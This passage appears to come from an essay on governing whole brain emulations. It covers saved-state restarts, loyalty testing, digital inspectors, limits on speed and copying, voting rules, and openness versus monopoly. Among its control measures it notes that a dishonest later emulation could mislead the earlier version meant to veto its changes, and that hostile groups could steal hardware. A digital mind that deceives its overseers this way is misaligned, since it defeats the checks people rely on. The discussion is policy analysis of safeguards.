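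A larger group also has more potential rivals. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley warns that groups of emulations with reason to fear one another might strike first, and that the fighting could escalate unpredictably. He adds that a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail, but an emulation with 1,000 times the resources could copy itself to gain 1,000 times the capacity. The members of the first group would therefore keep one another in check only while they had similar amounts of hardware.

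### Returning to a saved state

Restarting an emulation from a saved state prevents experience from changing it. Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, based on joint work with Shulman, describes repeatedly testing the same person from the beginning, then giving the copies narrow, carefully designed roles. Shulman would add staged situations and direct observation of the emulation's software to determine its loyalties before anyone relied on it.

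An emulation that restarted from a saved state every subjective week at 1,000 times human speed would restart every ten minutes of calendar time, or about 52,000 times a year. Each time, it would lose whatever it hadn't written down. As the saved state aged, the emulation would spend more of each week catching up with the world, and eventually its operators would need a newer saved state. If they replaced it once every calendar year with one from a copy that had lived for a subjective year, the emulation's character would still drift, but at a human pace, aging one year per calendar year instead of 1,000.

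How wrong this is depends on what happens to the copies. Bradley and Saad accept that a person may survive having her memory erased, but say that deleting a copy leaves nothing of that person. They don't think her makers could plead self-defence, because the makers knowingly created the danger. They compare deleting a mind that has threatened nobody to assassinating an innocent scientist because her skills could be misused. That comparison is weaker if the original person agreed to the arrangement and her copies still see deletion as losing a week's memories.

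Operators could also store old copies instead of deleting them. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests preserving early AI systems so that they can be compensated once strict safety measures are no longer needed. An emulation that believed the same promise might be less resentful. But an emulation that restarted every ten minutes would leave more than 52,000 stored copies a year, all of which would have to be revived to keep the promise.

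Restarting emulations could also make one set of values permanent. *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, by the writer Holden Karnofsky, describes software that returns a whole community to an earlier state if a different ruler or religion becomes dominant. According to *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, on Robin Hanson's blog, Karnofsky sees a substantial chance that totalitarian governments could use such control to stay in power for tens of billions of years. A community that kept forgetting what it had learned would fall behind its rivals, but its rulers could keep the research when they reset the people. Good intentions wouldn't remove the danger. If a government had fixed its officials' values in 1800, many of them would have been kind men who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

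Bostrom and Shulman suggest a more flexible arrangement, in which an earlier saved state of the mind approves or vetoes later changes. This addresses the problem that people nearly always endorse the values they have ended up with. The first saved state should be the judge, because if each version answered only to the one before it, many small losses could be approved and add up. The first state would sometimes veto improvements, as an official from 1800 might veto modern ones, and a dishonest later version could mislead it about what had changed. Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making many permanent choices early, especially ones that could remove the wish to reverse them.

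### A body, and time with ordinary people

A simulated body with hunger, tiredness and pain would make an emulation's life more like its original's, and regular contact would give it particular people to care about. Both address drift caused by experience. They take up computing power and working time, and contact could backfire if people treated the emulation badly.

American law offers a precedent by requiring diplomats to take leave at home after three years of continuous service abroad, which helps them stay in touch with the country they represent. The table applies this rule to an emulation that spends 30 days at human speed after every three subjective years of work.

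| Speed at work | Calendar time between leaves | Share of calendar time on leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times human speed | 26 hours | 96% |
| 100 times | 11 days | 73% |
| 10 times | 110 days | 21% |
| 2 times | 18 months | 5% |

Requiring emulations to keep company with ordinary people is practical at ten times human speed but unworkable at 1,000, so the rule is a safeguard only when combined with a speed limit. Gizmodo raises the related question of whether an emulation has a right to live in real time. Such a right would prevent an employer from cutting an emulation off from its family by speeding it up.

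### Limits on speed, copying and augmentation

A speed limit would reduce isolation, a limit on copying would weaken selection, and a limit on augmentation would prevent the changes in values that editing might cause. All three would reduce output. In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley would either forbid most of an emulation's advantages, perhaps allowing harmless ones such as backups, or attach conditions to them. The conditions could include giving up mental privacy, accepting close supervision by a well-aligned AI, and undergoing changes that make the emulation care more about others. The last condition seems risky because it would use one poorly understood edit to make up for another.

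Even without legal speed limits, the first emulations might run slowly because they would need so much computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. If the speed available for a given price doubles every two years, emulations that arrive ten years earlier start out 32 times slower. However, Salamon points out that better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. Hurrying would also leave less time to choose the first people to emulate well.

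Salamon also sees high speed as a way to gain time for designing safety measures. The United States was about four years ahead of its nearest rival in building a nuclear bomb. With a similar lead in emulation, and emulations that ran at 1,000 times human speed, the leader would have 4,000 subjective years for this work. But the emulations would have to stay trustworthy for that whole period or be restarted repeatedly.

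As hardware became cheaper, enforcing any limit would require access to private computers. Bostrom and Shulman propose a digital inspector that could see everything on a machine, report whether a crime was taking place, and forget the rest. Inspection would also help prevent grievances, since an owner could otherwise imprison or torture an emulation unseen. *Sims and Vulnerability* similarly argues that protecting vulnerable emulations depends mainly on designing institutions rather than on individual ethics. Inspection could fail if criminals used encryption to hide what they were running, and a government that could search every computer might abuse that power.

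Courts and term limits would need changes too. Eckersley says the secret court that oversees surveillance by America's National Security Agency has historically been a rubber stamp, approving most requests and often knowing few details. Judges who relied on a laboratory's own account of its emulations would probably do no better. A month-long trial would last 82 subjective years for a defendant running at 1,000 times human speed, unless the court paused him, in which case he would notice no delay. Punishment might not deter him either. Bostrom and Shulman observe that members of a group who willingly sacrifice themselves don't fear personal penalties, so the law might have to penalise the group's aims or whoever created it.

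At 1,000 times human speed, an emulated president elected for four years would govern for 4,000 subjective years, so the law would have to count terms in subjective time. It would also have to count all copies of one original as the same candidate. Otherwise, a president who reached the term limit could hand the office to a copy, who would probably be even more reliable than a political ally, and take it back later. Vladimir Putin did this with an ally when he reached Russia's limit of two consecutive terms in 2008, became prime minister, and returned as president four years later.

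### One vote for each original

Dearnaley would give each original person one vote, however many copies existed. An emulation would inherit the vote if the scan killed the original and share it if the original survived, and further copies would divide it again. Sixty-seven million copies of one person would have a single vote between them, so nobody could win an election by mass copying. The rule would not harm the economy, and giving emulations some say should make them less resentful. Bostrom and Shulman also say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the copying.

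Dearnaley would also divide one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth among the copies, which is a mistake. A million copies can share one vote, but dividing the right not to be tortured among them would leave them all unprotected and give them good reason to hate whoever wrote the law. Bostrom and Shulman allow the law to treat minds of equal moral status differently for practical reasons, such as to limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. Copies could therefore share a vote while each had full protection from abuse.

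The rule has other gaps. If someone stole a senator's saved state and started 999 copies, she could be left with a thousandth of her own vote. Emma, the emulation that Bradley and Saad imagine, is a mixture of thousands of people and has no single original. Emulations also needn't die. If 500,000 people die each year in a country of 50 million, and each leaves an emulation, the emulations of the dead would have as many votes as the living after a century.

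One of Dearnaley's readers replied that powerless people have often been the majority, and that every country still restricts who can vote. This casts doubt on whether governments would adopt the rule, though not on whether it would work. The United States Senate is a partial precedent, since every state has two senators whatever its population. This arrangement has lasted since 1789, helped by a clause in the constitution that no state can lose its equal share without its consent. Ordinary people might want a similar clause before emulations outnumbered them, but it would protect them only as long as emulations obeyed the constitution.

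### Open development or a monopoly

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that openness makes emulation technology safer if operators can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

As an invented example, suppose 100 groups could each run 1,000 emulations, and each group has a 1% chance of being hostile. If the technology is open, there is a 63% chance that at least one group is hostile. If computers are secure, a single hostile group controls only 1% of all emulations, and the other 99 groups can resist it. If the hostile group can steal half of everyone else's hardware, it controls just over half of all emulations. If one group has a monopoly on all 100,000 emulations, there is only a 1% chance that it is hostile, but a hostile group would control every emulation. That chance could be much higher if a monopoly attracted people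 who wanted power.

Eckersley and Sandberg mention arguments that computers can be made secure, and tentatively recommend open science and free software. Laboratories could publish their code for anyone to check while restricting access to brain scans and every saved state of an emulation.

The case for strict regulation or a monopoly rests more on the risk of accidents than on malice. Slow, careful augmentation protects an emulation's values only if everyone who can do it is patient, because one reckless laboratory could overtake the others. A monopoly could also turn away volunteers who didn't care what happened to their altered copies. People who worry more about the wrong group seizing power will probably prefer openness. Bad security undermines much of the case for a monopoly, because a thief who copied the monopoly's saved emulation states would end it immediately.

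*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that AI safety researchers who work in isolation probably won't understand enough to succeed, while those who work publicly have sped up AI without making it safe. Emulation research would repeat the pattern, because researchers would have to build partial emulations first, and AI developers could use those. A possible middle course is to license several independent operators and open them to public inspection. This would avoid a single point of failure and still limit how many groups could make a reckless mistake.

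### Competition between countries

Shulman thinks countries might drop their regulations for fear of falling behind a country that had none. How quickly this happened would depend on how fast economies grew. If two economies start at the same size, and one grows by 3% a year while regulations hold the other to 2.7%, the first takes more than two centuries to become twice as large as the second. If the first instead doubles every month and the second every two months, the first is 64 times as large after a year.

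Competing governments would first abandon limits on speed, copying and augmentation, along with leave at human speed, because all of these reduce output. Choosing the first people carefully would take few resources, though a government in a race might skip it to save time. Competition could encourage restarting emulations from saved states, which Shulman expects to raise productivity. But governments would then be doing it for output, and might choose the saved states that worked hardest over the kindest ones.

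Treaties could relieve some of this pressure. Eckersley thought the treaty on landmines had been about as effective as a good treaty could be, though many countries, including the United States, Russia and China, had never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left it because they feared Russia. Landmines matter far less to a country's power than emulations might, so countries would be much more tempted to reject or leave a treaty on emulation.

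Bostrom and Shulman suggest that digital minds could enforce such agreements. Two countries that distrusted each other could build an enforcer together, or the less technically skilled country could design it and the more skilled one inspect it. Having the less skilled country design it would stop the other from hiding a function that the less skilled country couldn't find, but this would fail if the less skilled country couldn't build a capable enforcer. The agreement would also have to be extraordinarily stable. If emulations running at 1,000 times human speed had one war or revolution per subjective century, ordinary people would live through ten a year.
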